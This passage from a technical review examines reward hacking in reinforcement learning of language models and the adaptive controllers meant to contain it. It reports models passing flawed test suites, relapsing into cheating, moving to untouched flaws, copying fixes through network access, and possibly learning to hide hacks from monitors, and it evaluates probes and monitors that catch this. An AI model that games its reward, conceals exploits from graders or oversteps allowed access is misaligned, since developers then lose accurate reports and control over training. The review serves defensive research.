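The probe gave its warning about 40 steps before the hacking, but about 24 steps after the true reward had peaked. Before obvious hacks took over, the model had started to write programs that passed the incomplete test suite but only part of the complete one. A controller that responds only to a recognizable exploit would miss this damage, which resembles the gradual overoptimization described in the last section more than the sudden discovery of an exploit.

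The probe score still predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate did. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high probe score averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, while those with a hack rate of 15% to 30% but a low probe score averaged 25%. However, the probe requires showing the model examples of cheating, so it suits known types of exploit better than new ones.

A later experiment is relevant to whether a policy unlearns an exploit when conditions change, an issue from the feedback model. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues switched the training reward to the complete test suite. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the probe score hardly moved. After 80 steps, they switched back to the flawed suite. The hack rate then reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

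A controller would have very little time to react to such a relapse. With the 95% smoothing described earlier, the average delay is 19 steps, nearly as long as the relapse took. And because the model behaved well in between, a controller that used only recent rewards would have no record that the model had learned to cheat.

When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three flaws and continued training, the model switched to exploiting the third. Within 60 steps, it exploited that flaw in 49% to 61% of responses, depending on which flaw remained. An engineer who fixes a flaw and then sees the reward recover quickly should check whether the model has found another.

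### Signals that compete with proxy speed

Giving a monitor the reward scores does not necessarily help it find the onset of hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested an AI monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, in each of the six runs where hacking occurred. It missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, and its estimates of the onset in the other three were off by a total of 217 steps. An otherwise identical monitor that also saw the proxy scores missed the same three runs and was off by a total of 300 steps in the others.

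This is weak evidence against using proxy speed as a signal, because the monitor judged each step separately and three scores from one step are almost useless for estimating the slope of the average. It does show that high scores on individual responses are a weak clue by themselves.

An AI agent that could search the training log, compare early and late responses and run its own calculations did much better. It found the hacking in all six runs and estimated the onset to within 16 steps in five of them, but its estimate was 82 steps late for the slow three-part format. The agent also had the scores, so its advantage came from comparing responses over time. But it worked with the complete log after training finished, which is easier than raising an alarm during the run.

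Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a signal that does work during training. They designed a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, keeping what helps to predict human preferences and discarding as much of the rest as possible. Responses from the model before reinforcement learning form a cloud in this compressed space, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance d of a new response s from the cloud is given by

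$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu).$$

This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original responses varied little. A response is an outlier if fewer than 1% of the original responses would be expected to lie at least that far out. The warning signal is the share of new responses that are outliers.

In runs with an ordinary reward model, the outlier share stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used the outlier share to decide when to stop two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 judged the results much better than those of full-length training, and better than those of training with a KL penalty. They don't give the outlier share at which they stopped, so another team could not copy their stopping rule directly.

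The outlier share improves on drift because it ignores many changes in wording that are irrelevant to preferences. But it still measures how unusual the responses are rather than how bad they are. The researchers checked it against GPT-4's labels for repetitive, overcautious or irrelevant responses, which are unusual almost by definition. In the puzzle run described at the start, the model had also learned to write correct programs unlike any it had written before. A sharp rise in outliers might have stopped that run just as it began to succeed.

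Measuring the true reward avoids this problem if the measurements are frequent enough. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that ends training runs on shared computers when their evaluation scores show overoptimization. On generated workloads, evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The paper also found that training loss could not reliably distinguish hacking runs from healthy ones, because it kept falling or stayed level in both.

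Even the 5% interval may be too long for a fast exploit. In a run of 600 steps, it means one evaluation every 30 steps. If an exploit spread as fast as the favoured words did on HealthBench, it could go from 20% of responses to more than 80% between two evaluations. As with the audits suggested earlier, a fast rise in the proxy could trigger the next evaluation early. The three-part format would not trigger an early evaluation, but it spread slowly enough for the regular ones to catch it.

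### Hacking in production training

In production training, unlike in these experiments, nobody knows all the exploits in advance. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, describes reinforcement learning on a large mix of coding, office, visual and cybersecurity tasks. The run for the larger model, with about a trillion parameters, cost $2.6 million. In early experiments, the developers noticed that their models tended to hack the reward.

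A common exploit in coding tasks was to look up the answer. Asked to fix a bug in an old version of a public software project, the model would install a newer version, download the corrected file or read the discussion of the original fix, then copy the solution. These patches pass the tests and may well be correct. The developers objected to how the model obtained the fix, which even a perfect test suite would not measure. An audit with more thorough tests, as in the ratio test suggested earlier, would therefore find that the proxy and the stricter measure agreed.

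Xiaomi's developers removed leaked solutions from the training environments and blocked network access. They then had an AI agent search for remaining exploits, and repeated the process until it could find none. During training, they regularly audited records of what the model had done, and they report that this was how they found new exploits. Their account of reward hacking doesn't describe the reward curve when an exploit appeared, or mention proxy speed as a warning sign.

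Xiaomi also set the reward to zero when a grader confirmed a hack. Training compared 16 attempts at each problem and reinforced those that did better than the group's average. Suppose 4 attempts succeed honestly, 4 pass by hacking and 8 fail, and each pass earns a reward of 1. Without the correction, the average is 0.5, so the honest successes and the hacks are both 0.5 above it. With the reward for confirmed hacks set to zero, the recalculated average is 0.25. The honest successes are then 0.75 above average, and the hacks are 0.25 below it, like the failures.

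The correction applies only to hacks that the grader confirms, so any it misses still earn reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, whom Deng and colleagues cite, warned that a model may learn to hide its hacking if training penalizes what a monitor detects. If that happened here, the grader would confirm fewer hacks even if the model hacked as often as before.

The correction would help a controller based on speed, because confirmed hacks earn nothing and a rise in the corrected reward is therefore better evidence of real progress. But another part of Xiaomi's method could make the speed misleading. To avoid wasting computation, training drops every problem on which all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail. An undetected exploit that works every time on a problem would therefore remove that problem from the batch, and the average reward on the remaining problems might not rise even as the exploit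 spread. A controller would need to calculate proxy speed before this filtering.

Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post by Anthropic as reporting that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them. As they describe it, the bottleneck was reviewing and repairing environments after hacks had been detected. Detecting hacks faster would do little to relieve this bottleneck unless it also helped engineers decide which runs to examine first.

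## Tests of controllers that respond to drift or safety cost

When the proxy improves quickly, a controller that responds to drift or safety cost tightens the constraint only if the policy is also moving far or measured harm is rising. Some exploits cause one or both of these, and others cause neither.

### PPO's penalty on each update

PPO reuses each batch of samples for several rounds of training, which can push the policy too far at once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed two ways to prevent this. One clips the objective, so that training gains nothing from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. The other charges a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the policy as it stood before the update, then adjusts β. If the update moved the policy a distance d and the target distance is d*, the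 rule is

$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta/2 & \text{if } d < d^*/1.5 \\ 2\beta & \text{if } d > 1.5\,d^* \\ \beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a target of 0.01 nats, β halves after an update of less than 0.0067 nats and doubles after one of more than 0.015.

This rule partly offsets a fast gain in proxy reward. Let s be how steeply the proxy reward rises in the best available direction. For small updates, the best update under the penalty moves the policy a distance proportional to (s/β)² and raises the proxy reward in proportion to s²/β. Suppose each update moves the policy the target distance until the policy finds an exploit that doubles s. The next update moves it four times the target distance and raises the proxy reward by four times as much as before. The controller then doubles β, which brings the distance back to the target and reduces the gain per update to twice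 what it was before the exploit. PPO's penalty is therefore a weak tightening rule, since it halves the speedup in this example but does not remove it.

On a plateau, updates become small, so β falls and the policy can move more freely. *Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026) uses a PID version of the rule to schedule electricity use on dairy farms, and likewise describes a penalty that rises when updates are too large and falls when learning slows. Loosening the penalty on a plateau agrees with the theory discussed earlier.

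A larger weakness of PPO's penalty is that it measures distance from the previous policy, which changes with each update. After 100 updates of 0.01 nats each, total drift is about 1 nat if the updates go in unrelated directions, but roughly 100 nats if they all go in the same direction, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. An exploit that keeps earning reward keeps pushing updates in the same direction. This may be why drift in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs grew with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty on total drift.

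Schulman and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The best adaptive penalty scored 0.74, the best fixed penalty 0.72 and the best clipped version 0.82. With no constraint, the score was −0.39. Adapting β was barely better than choosing a good fixed value, but the score depended less on the initial choice of setting. The three adaptive settings scored between 0.68 and 0.74, while the fixed ones scored as low as 0.62. These tasks had no separate true reward, so the results are about stable learning, not reward hacking.

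### A target for total drift

Ziegler and colleagues measured drift from the frozen reference policy instead. Their controller, mentioned earlier, is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\left[1 + 0.1\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\right],$$

where the clip function cuts off any value outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2. They used targets of 6 nats for training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for training it to write cheerful text. For summarization they kept β fixed.

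Suppose the target is 10 nats. Whenever drift is below 8 nats, the clipped error is −0.2, so β falls by 2% per update and halves in about 34 updates. Whenever drift is above 12 nats, β rises by 2% per update, whether drift is 13 nats or 50. Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller, but in the terms used earlier it is integral control, because each update multiplies β by a correction and the logarithm of β therefore accumulates past errors. This can cause integral windup. If a run takes 200 updates to reach 80% of its target, β has by then fallen to under 2% of its initial value and needs at least another 200 updates to return to it.

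Fast proxy gains affect this rule only through drift. If the policy finds a high-reward behaviour and drift jumps from 2 nats to 7, β keeps falling because drift is still below the target of 8. Even when drift is above the target, β rises slowly compared with a fast exploit. In the planted-bias experiment, use of the favoured words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, while the controller can raise β by at most 43% in 18 updates. If drift stays below 80% of the target, β falls by 30% over the same period.

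A policy can adopt many exploits with little drift. If the reference policy uses an exploit in a fraction q of its responses, a policy that always uses it but is otherwise unchanged has drifted by ln(1/q) nats. A target of 10 nats therefore permits constant use of any exploit that appears in at least 1 in 22,000 of the reference policy's responses, and a target of 6 nats permits constant use of any that appears in at least 1 in 400. In the legal-reasoning run described earlier, accuracy fell with almost no drift, so a controller with either target would have loosened the constraint throughout the decline.

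A programming error at OpenAI gave an extreme example of how a policy can go wrong while still writing coherent text. Ziegler and colleagues report that a code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The resulting model pursued the opposite of the intended reward but still wrote natural language. Because labelers had given very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run, which would add a signal that comes from neither the reward nor the drift.

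The controller is still in use. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements it, and according to the documentation, drift below the target lowers the coefficient, "thereby relaxing the KL penalty". *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by a factor that grows exponentially with the excess drift. It also keeps β between a minimum and a maximum, which prevents the long decline in the example above.

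Another recent version uses full PID control. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and wanted the same drift in all of them. A fixed β produced different drift at different model sizes, much as it had with different random seeds for Ziegler and colleagues. They set a target of 0.15 nats and used gains of 5 (proportional), 0.01 (integral) and 50 (derivative). The derivative term responds only to rising drift, and β never goes below 0.05. They report stable tracking with no oscillation or overshoot.

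Smoothing almost completely prevents the derivative part from raising β before drift reaches the target. The controller keeps 99% of the old smoothed derivative at each step, so as drift rises from zero, the smoothed derivative can never exceed 1% of the current drift. At a drift of 0.14 nats, the derivative part contributes at most 50 × 0.0014 = 0.07, and the proportional part contributes 5 × (−0.01) = −0.05. The sum, 0.02, is below the minimum of 0.05, so β stays at the minimum. It cannot begin to rise until drift is about 97% of the target. Above the target, the controller responds much more strongly than Ziegler and colleagues' rule. A drift of 0.20 nats immediately raises β to at least 0.25, five times the minimum.

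In *Pixelis*, the controller's derivative term tightens the constraint when drift is rising and loosens it when drift is falling. *Pixelis* tunes the controller to reach its target within 200 steps and overshoot by less than 10%. The derivative term is off for the first 100 steps.

### A different β in direct preference optimization

Rules for adapting β do not carry over directly to DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of responses. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that β there acts as the inverse temperature of a classifier. The probability that the model assigns to the chosen response being the better one is

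$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}},$$

where m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. At the start, m is 0 and the pull on m is β/2, so a higher β makes the first updates larger. But a higher β also reduces the change needed in the end. If 90% of labelers prefer one response, the model fits their choices when m = 2.2/β, which is 22 for β = 0.1 and 4.4 for β = 0.5. Raising β in DPO can therefore speed up movement in the short run and restrict it in the long run.

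Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, warns that, in the short run, a high β amplifies updates and causes too much drift. Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, has a fast loop that raises β for batches on which the model is uncertain, to enforce a clearer preference, and a slow loop that uses smoothed KL divergence to regulate drift. Chai reports consistent improvements over fixed, scheduled and other adaptive values of β. Lee and colleagues adjust β for each pair of responses, lowering it if they estimate that a slightly lower value would separate the two responses more clearly, and raising it if a higher value would. None of these rules responds to how fast a proxy reward is rising.

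### PID control of safety cost

Safety cost is a more direct signal than drift because it is meant to measure harm. In the usual formulation, training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost J_C below a limit d. The traditional Lagrange multiplier method adds the excess cost to the multiplier at every iteration:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + K_I(J_C - d)\}.$$

This too is integral control, as Stooke and colleagues recognized. The multiplier starts to grow only after the policy has broken the limit, and the accumulated multiplier is still high when the cost comes back down. Cost and multiplier therefore oscillate, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

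Their remedy calculates the multiplier afresh at each iteration from three parts. With (x)₊ meaning x if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

$$\Delta = J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow (I + \Delta)_+, \qquad \partial = (J_C - J_{C,\text{prev}})_+,$$

$$\lambda = (K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial)_+.$$

The derivative term counts only increases in cost, so it never opposes a decrease. The table shows a policy approaching a cost limit of 25 from an earlier cost of 10, with illustrative gains of K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.5.

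| Cost | Proportional part | Integral part | Derivative part | Multiplier | Multiplier with integral part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | −0.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 23 | −0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 24 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 26 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

The multiplier λ reaches 2.8 while the cost is still within the limit. The method weights the reward by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ), so reducing cost then has 74% of the weight in the update. This early response depends on how fast the cost is rising. If the cost had gone from 16 to 17, the derivative part would have been 0.5, too small to outweigh the −0.8 from the proportional part, and the multiplier would have stayed at zero.

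Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves around a floor with hazards. The robot earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. Hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so pursuing reward tends to raise cost. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged walker with 12 joints. The researchers varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, trained four runs per setting, and added up how far the cost exceeded the limit over all of training.

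The traditional method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Adding the proportional part reduced the total excess cost in all four environments studied closely, as long as K_I was below 0.1. In the hardest of these, it also reached combinations of high reward and low cost that the traditional method could not reach at any setting. A high K_I alone could also suppress the cost, but it lowered the reward, apparently because the multiplier swung between extremes and left the policy few iterations to learn the task. Adding the derivative part removed the remaining overshoot in the example shown and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

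In one of their experiments, which resembles a relaxing rule, they raised the cost limit in the middle of training, from 10 to 35 in one environment and from 50 to 100 in another. The policy's cost rose to the new limit, but with derivative control it rose more gradually and overshot less. This suggests that a second controller that responds to rising harm can make it safer to loosen a limit during a run.

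Stooke and colleagues also addressed the loss of influence that a fixed cost multiplier suffers when rewards grow, which matters during fast proxy gains. If reward and cost start with equal influence on the update and an exploit makes the reward gradient ten times as steep, the cost's share of the update falls from a half to one-eleventh. Their fix multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, which would keep the cost's share at a half in this example. When they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, training with this correction followed almost the same course each time. The correction gives the cost more weight as the proxy gets steeper, without needing an estimate of proxy speed.

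PID Lagrangian control depends on the cost measure because it responds to how fast measured harm changes, not how fast reward improves. If reward rises quickly while the measured cost stays flat, the multiplier does not change. This is appropriate when the gain is genuine, but not when it comes from an exploit that the cost measure misses. For example, a cost model trained to recognize toxic text would assign no cost to a policy that rewrites its own tests.

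*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains an agent to choose how long a physical system can wait before its next control signal. One baseline uses a Lagrange multiplier with a violation limit of 1%. When balancing a pole on a cart, the best saved version of this baseline had almost no violations. With the final version, episodes often ended early, and the average cost did not reflect this failure. On a pendulum task, the best version violated the safety condition 8% of the time and the final version 43% of the time, with very large differences between runs. A method that overrode unsafe actions had no violations.

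Underestimating the cost causes a milder form of the same problem, because the multiplier falls too early. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) keeps the PID formula above but applies it to a cost estimate corrected for this bias.

### Multipliers in language-model alignment

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on Safe RLHF. A response's reward is its helpfulness score minus a multiplier times its harm score. Public 7-billion-parameter models called Beaver supply both scores, and their developers trained them on the same preference dataset. An error in that dataset could therefore make a response look both more helpful and less harmful than it is. The method also caps the multiplier. If the cap were 5, for example, an exploit that added 12 points of helpfulness and 2 points of harm would still gain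 2 points of reward. A large enough exploit would therefore continue to produce fast proxy gains after the multiplier reached its cap.

Several recent papers try to fix the instability of the multiplier. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the usual guarantees hold only for an average over the policies that training passes through, and developers cannot average the parameters of a large model this way. The paper replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is above the limit. This removes the lag, but also any response to how fast the cost is rising. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also notes that guarantees for an average do not cover the last policy, which is the one developers deploy, and proposes "optimistic" updates. In their standard form, such updates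 add the latest change in the excess cost to the excess itself. Summing them over time gives a proportional part and an integral part, which is close to the controller that Stooke and colleagues derived from engineering.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds a single suitable multiplier by solving a one-dimensional problem and applies it while the model generates text, with no further training. A fast rise in reward during training therefore cannot disturb the constraint, but the multiplier still relies on the learned cost model.

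*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a multiplier to train robot-control models that take images and instructions as input. It has no KL penalty and uses PPO-style clipping to keep updates small. It rescales reward and cost separately to a common scale before combining them, so an exploit worth ten points affects the update no more than one worth a single point if the pattern of successes and failures is the same. Like the gradient correction in Safety Gym, this prevents an exploit with a large reward from outweighing the cost.

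The Safety Gym results may be too encouraging for language models, which usually have several constraints at once, on drift, harm and perhaps length. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on a task with multiple constraints, using gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues. Only a narrow range of settings, such as an integral gain of 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. The paper suggests that the constraints interfere with one another because they all act through the same policy update.

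### Limits that change with stage or competence

Safe reinforcement learning also has a tradition of changing the limit itself during training, and most of these methods start loose and tighten. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a cost limit of η times the final value d and lowers it in a straight line:

$$d' = \left(\eta - (\eta-1)\,\frac{\min(e_{\max},\,e)}{e_{\max}}\right)d,$$

where e is the current epoch (a fixed-length stage of training). With d = 25, η = 2 and e_max = 100, the limit is 50 at the start, 37.5 at epoch 50 and 25 from epoch 100 on. The paper gives two reasons. Early cost predictions are inaccurate, so a strict limit would punish harmless behavior, and a policy that settles into a safe routine too soon may never learn the task.

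*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) moves the cost target smoothly from the policy's current cost to the limit, without overshooting. A new policy is usually far from safe, and demanding full compliance at once makes the controller's multiplier swing and the cost spike. *PACT* (2026) scales its constraint multipliers from 0 to 1 in stages when training robot-manipulation policies, because imposing the constraints all at once can move the policy into unfamiliar situations where it can no longer do the task.

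The size of each change matters as well as its direction. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot fell about 1,100 times in training when its safety radius changed linearly, 5,800 times when the radius changed in four jumps, and 30,300 times when it stayed at its maximum. The constant setting also earned only a tenth of the reward. A controller driven by noisy proxy speed would make many abrupt changes, which is another reason to limit how much it can alter the constraint in one step.

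Designers can also make the task harder during training while keeping the safety limit fixed. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tasks in which the agent learns from images, starting with easier levels raised the reward on one task from 6.65 to 18.82, while the cost rose only from 3.89 to 4.90. *HASARD* notes that research combining curricula with safe reinforcement learning "remains sparse".

Starting with a loose constraint permits harm during training. This is acceptable in a simulator if the policy can later unlearn the harmful behavior, but the quick relapse that Beigi and colleagues observed is a reason to doubt that it can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah, 2020) proposes the opposite approach, in which an automatic instructor steps in whenever the agent is about to violate a constraint. The instructor doesn't need to know how to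 do the task or how the environment works, but the choice of intervention affects how fast the agent learns.

These schedules mostly depend on elapsed time. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) instead tightens a limit according to what the policy can already do. Its language model earned a reward only if it solved a math problem within a set number of tokens. For each problem, the method uses recent attempts to pick the smallest token limit, no lower than the final target, under which at least half of those attempts would have succeeded. If fewer than half are correct even without a limit, the required success rate drops to the fraction that are correct.

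The rule responds to the level of success, but the speed of improvement affects it indirectly. Because the allowance keeps success near 50%, the limit tightens whenever the model improves, and it tightens faster when the model improves faster. The method is therefore a tightening rule in practice, but it avoids the main objection to such rules, that they stall learning, because the limit never tightens beyond what the model can manage about half the time.

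A theorem shows how much the adaptive limit can help in a tree of H successive choices between left and right, where only the path that always goes left meets the final limit. A random policy finds that path once in 2^H attempts, so training under the final limit takes exponentially long. The adaptive limit first accepts half of all paths and then narrows, and the number of attempts needed grows only with the cube of H. For H = 20 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 12,400 attempts, compared with about a million (2^20) under the final limit.

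On a set of arithmetic word problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 74% accuracy within the final token limit, compared with 61% when training used that limit from the start. Training with no limit gave 91% accuracy, but none of the answers was short enough. A fixed schedule of exponential tightening worked well when every task had the same target but inconsistently when targets differed. This is evidence for using feedback rather than a preset schedule, though in a setting where the constraint, a token count, could be measured exactly and had no hidden flaws to exploit.

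The best example of loosening on success comes from automated tutoring. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) trains a policy that chooses what a student studies next. The policy's reward is engagement, such as completed tasks and time spent, which is a poor proxy for learning. In records from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning platform, 26.5% of interactions showed engagement without any gain in mastery, compared with 3.1% on a Chinese mathematics platform.

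The policy may offer a topic only when the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is above a threshold, so calculus stays unavailable until the student has learned algebra. The constraint relaxes as mastery grows, but mastery is not part of the reward. A policy that keeps students busy with easy exercises gains engagement without unlocking new topics. Other constraints penalize undemanding activities and engagement without learning.

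In tests on simulated students and on data from both platforms, this was the only method that reduced the severity of reward hacking in every condition. Its mastery gains were 18.3% higher than the baselines' on the Taiwanese data and 54.0% higher on the Chinese data, and its engagement was competitive. Adjusting the reward, or filtering out forbidden topics after training, did no better than using no constraint.

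This supports relaxing a constraint when a separate measure of competence improves, which differs from relaxing it when the proxy improves. The separate measure must be hard to inflate. Tutoring systems estimate mastery from students' answers. If a policy found exercises that students could pass without understanding, it might raise both engagement and estimated mastery, and the system would then open new topics too early.

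## Test of a controller that relaxes when reward rises fast

SAFE, Maity's method for training language models from human feedback, loosens its limit on drift when the proxy reward itself rises quickly, with no separate measure of competence. This makes it probably the most direct published test of a relaxing rule. Training was more stable than with ordinary PPO, but after the first few dozen steps the reward rarely rose fast enough to relax the limit.

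### How SAFE sets the limit

Maity designed SAFE to prevent some common failures of PPO, in which the reward oscillates or collapses, the outputs lose their variety, or the policy suddenly drifts far from the reference. The controller smooths the average reward of each batch, keeping 95% of the old average R at every step. Its error is the change in that average minus a target of 0.001:

$$e_t = (R_t - R_{t-1}) - 0.001.$$

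A PID rule turns the error into a limit on drift,

$$\tau_t = \varphi_t\left(\tau_{\text{base}} + K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_k e_k + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\right),$$

and SAFE replaces any result below 0.1 or above 0.6 with the nearer bound. The multiplier φ depends on the phase of training.

| Phase | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Fewer than 50 steps so far | 1.5 |
| Climbing | Mean reward over the last 50 steps is more than 0.01 above that of the 50 before | 1.2 |
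| Converged | Not climbing, mean reward above 0.7, standard deviation below 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Plateau | Anything else | 0.8 |

Maity argues for relaxing the limit when reward rises fast because the rise marks a productive region that the policy should keep exploring. When improvement stalls, a tighter limit keeps the policy from drifting for no gain, and the integral term forces the limit to tighten if the stall lasts. This argument assumes that a rise in the proxy is productive, which is the point in dispute.

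The policy pays no penalty while its smoothed drift D is below the limit. Above it, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,(D-\tau)^2 \times \max\left(0.5,\ \frac{2.0}{H+0.1}\right),$$

where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices of the next token are. Because the formula squares the excess drift, a modest change in the limit has a large effect. For a policy with a drift of 0.45, raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.42 cuts the penalty by 96%.

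The entropy factor is meant to catch exploits that make the output repetitive. It doubles the penalty at an entropy of 0.9 and halves it at 3.9 or more. But Maity reports that entropy stayed above 2.0 throughout training, so the factor was always below 0.96 and could only weaken the penalty. An exploit that adds a favoured word to an otherwise varied answer would hardly lower entropy.

A variant called Asymmetric-KL also penalizes fast-rising drift, measured by the change in drift over the last few steps. If an exploit raised both reward and drift quickly, this penalty would work against the speed-based limit, increasing while the limit loosened. SAFE's final objective leaves the penalty out, although Maity still counts it among SAFE's possible defences against reward hacking.

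### What the published numbers imply

Maity does not report the three gains, the base limit or λ, so readers cannot reconstruct the limit exactly from the paper. They can still learn a good deal about how the controller behaves from the published numbers.

The smoothed reward moves 5% of the way towards each new batch, so a batch only 0.02 above the running average already meets the target. The reward's reported rolling standard deviation under SAFE was 0.0123. If the true average were flat and the noise were normal with that standard deviation, about one batch in 18 would meet the target by chance.

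This noise matters only if the proportional gain is large. The error is −0.001 when the reward is flat and +0.001 when it rises at twice the target speed. With K_P = 1, that difference changes the limit by only 0.002. With a base limit of 0.30, the phase multiplier raises the limit from 0.24 during a plateau to 0.36 during a climb, and K_P would have to be about 60 to match that. Unless Maity used unusually large gains, the phase detector probably caused most of the loosening.

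The phase detector also relaxes the limit when reward rises fast, but its threshold is lower. For successive 50-step averages to differ by 0.01, reward has to rise by only 0.0002 per step, a fifth of the PID target. At speeds between those two, the multiplier loosens the limit while the proportional term tightens it. The detector is also less sensitive to noise. Independent batch noise of 0.0123 gives the difference between the averages a standard deviation of about 0.0025, so the threshold is four standard deviations from zero.

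The integral term has a more serious problem. Holding the target speed for 2,000 steps would require the reward to rise by 2.0, but the highest reward in any run was 0.748. The sum of errors equals the total gain minus 0.001 per step, as explained in the earlier section on feedback. If the reward gains 0.1 in total, the sum reaches its lower bound of −1 at about step 1,100. If the code starts the running average at zero, the sum first jumps by about 0.7 as the average catches up, and it reaches the bound at about step 1,700 instead.

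Its effect on the limit depends on the integral gain K_I, which is unreported. With a base limit of 0.30 and a multiplier of 1.0, the limit ends at 0.29 if K_I is 0.01, at 0.20 if K_I is 0.1, and at the minimum of 0.10 if K_I is 0.2 or more. The term barely matters when the gain is small, but with a large gain SAFE tightens the limit late in the run almost regardless of the reward.

The number of steps is uncertain. Maity gives a total training time of 1,952 seconds and an average of 3.90 seconds per step, which fits 500 steps rather than 2,000. If the controller updated only 500 times, the sum in the first example would end at −0.4.

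SAFE's limit is also looser than it looks, because it applies to the average drift per token. Responses averaged about 127 tokens, so a limit between 0.1 and 0.6 allows roughly 13 to 76 nats per response. By the earlier formula, an exploit that the reference policy uses in 1% of its responses can spread to all of them with 4.6 nats of drift per response, or 0.036 per token. That is well below 0.1, the strictest limit SAFE can set, so no limit in its range would prevent the exploit unless other changes had already used most of the allowed drift.

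### Results against PPO

Maity trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on 5,000 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Training updated only small add-on matrices, a common way to save memory. The reward came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison runs used the same data and computing budget.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean reward over the final 50 steps | Highest reward | Crashes | Value-loss spikes | Mean drift estimate (nats per token) |
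|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.748 | 0 | 435 | −0.053 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.689 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 2 | 28 | 0.131 |
| Asymmetric-KL variant | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.747 | 2 | 1,256 | −0.241 |

A crash is a fall of more than 20% from the recent average. A value-loss spike is a step on which the critic, the part of PPO that predicts rewards, makes unusually large errors.

SAFE's advantage over PPO is stability. Its mean reward was 5% higher, but its final reward was only 0.4% higher and its peak was the same, so it avoided bad stretches without reaching a better policy. That is still useful if crashes would otherwise force engineers to restart a run. The spikes in value loss are a drawback, and Maity attributes them to the way SAFE combines its two critics, which favours the lower prediction.

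Maity also reports a t-test on the rewards at individual steps, with a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁵. The test treats the steps of a run as independent samples. It shows that these runs had different average rewards, but provides little evidence about whether SAFE would do better again with new random seeds.

It is also impossible to tell which component helped, because SAFE changes the critic, the limit and the penalty together. Maity acknowledges that their separate contributions are unclear. The paper lists a further safeguard, which shrinks any update that would move the policy too far, among the components used in the experiment, but Maity writes elsewhere that the code did not activate it during training. The Asymmetric-KL variant did worse than SAFE on almost every measure, but the two versions differ in several ways besides the penalty on fast-rising drift, so that penalty may not be the reason.

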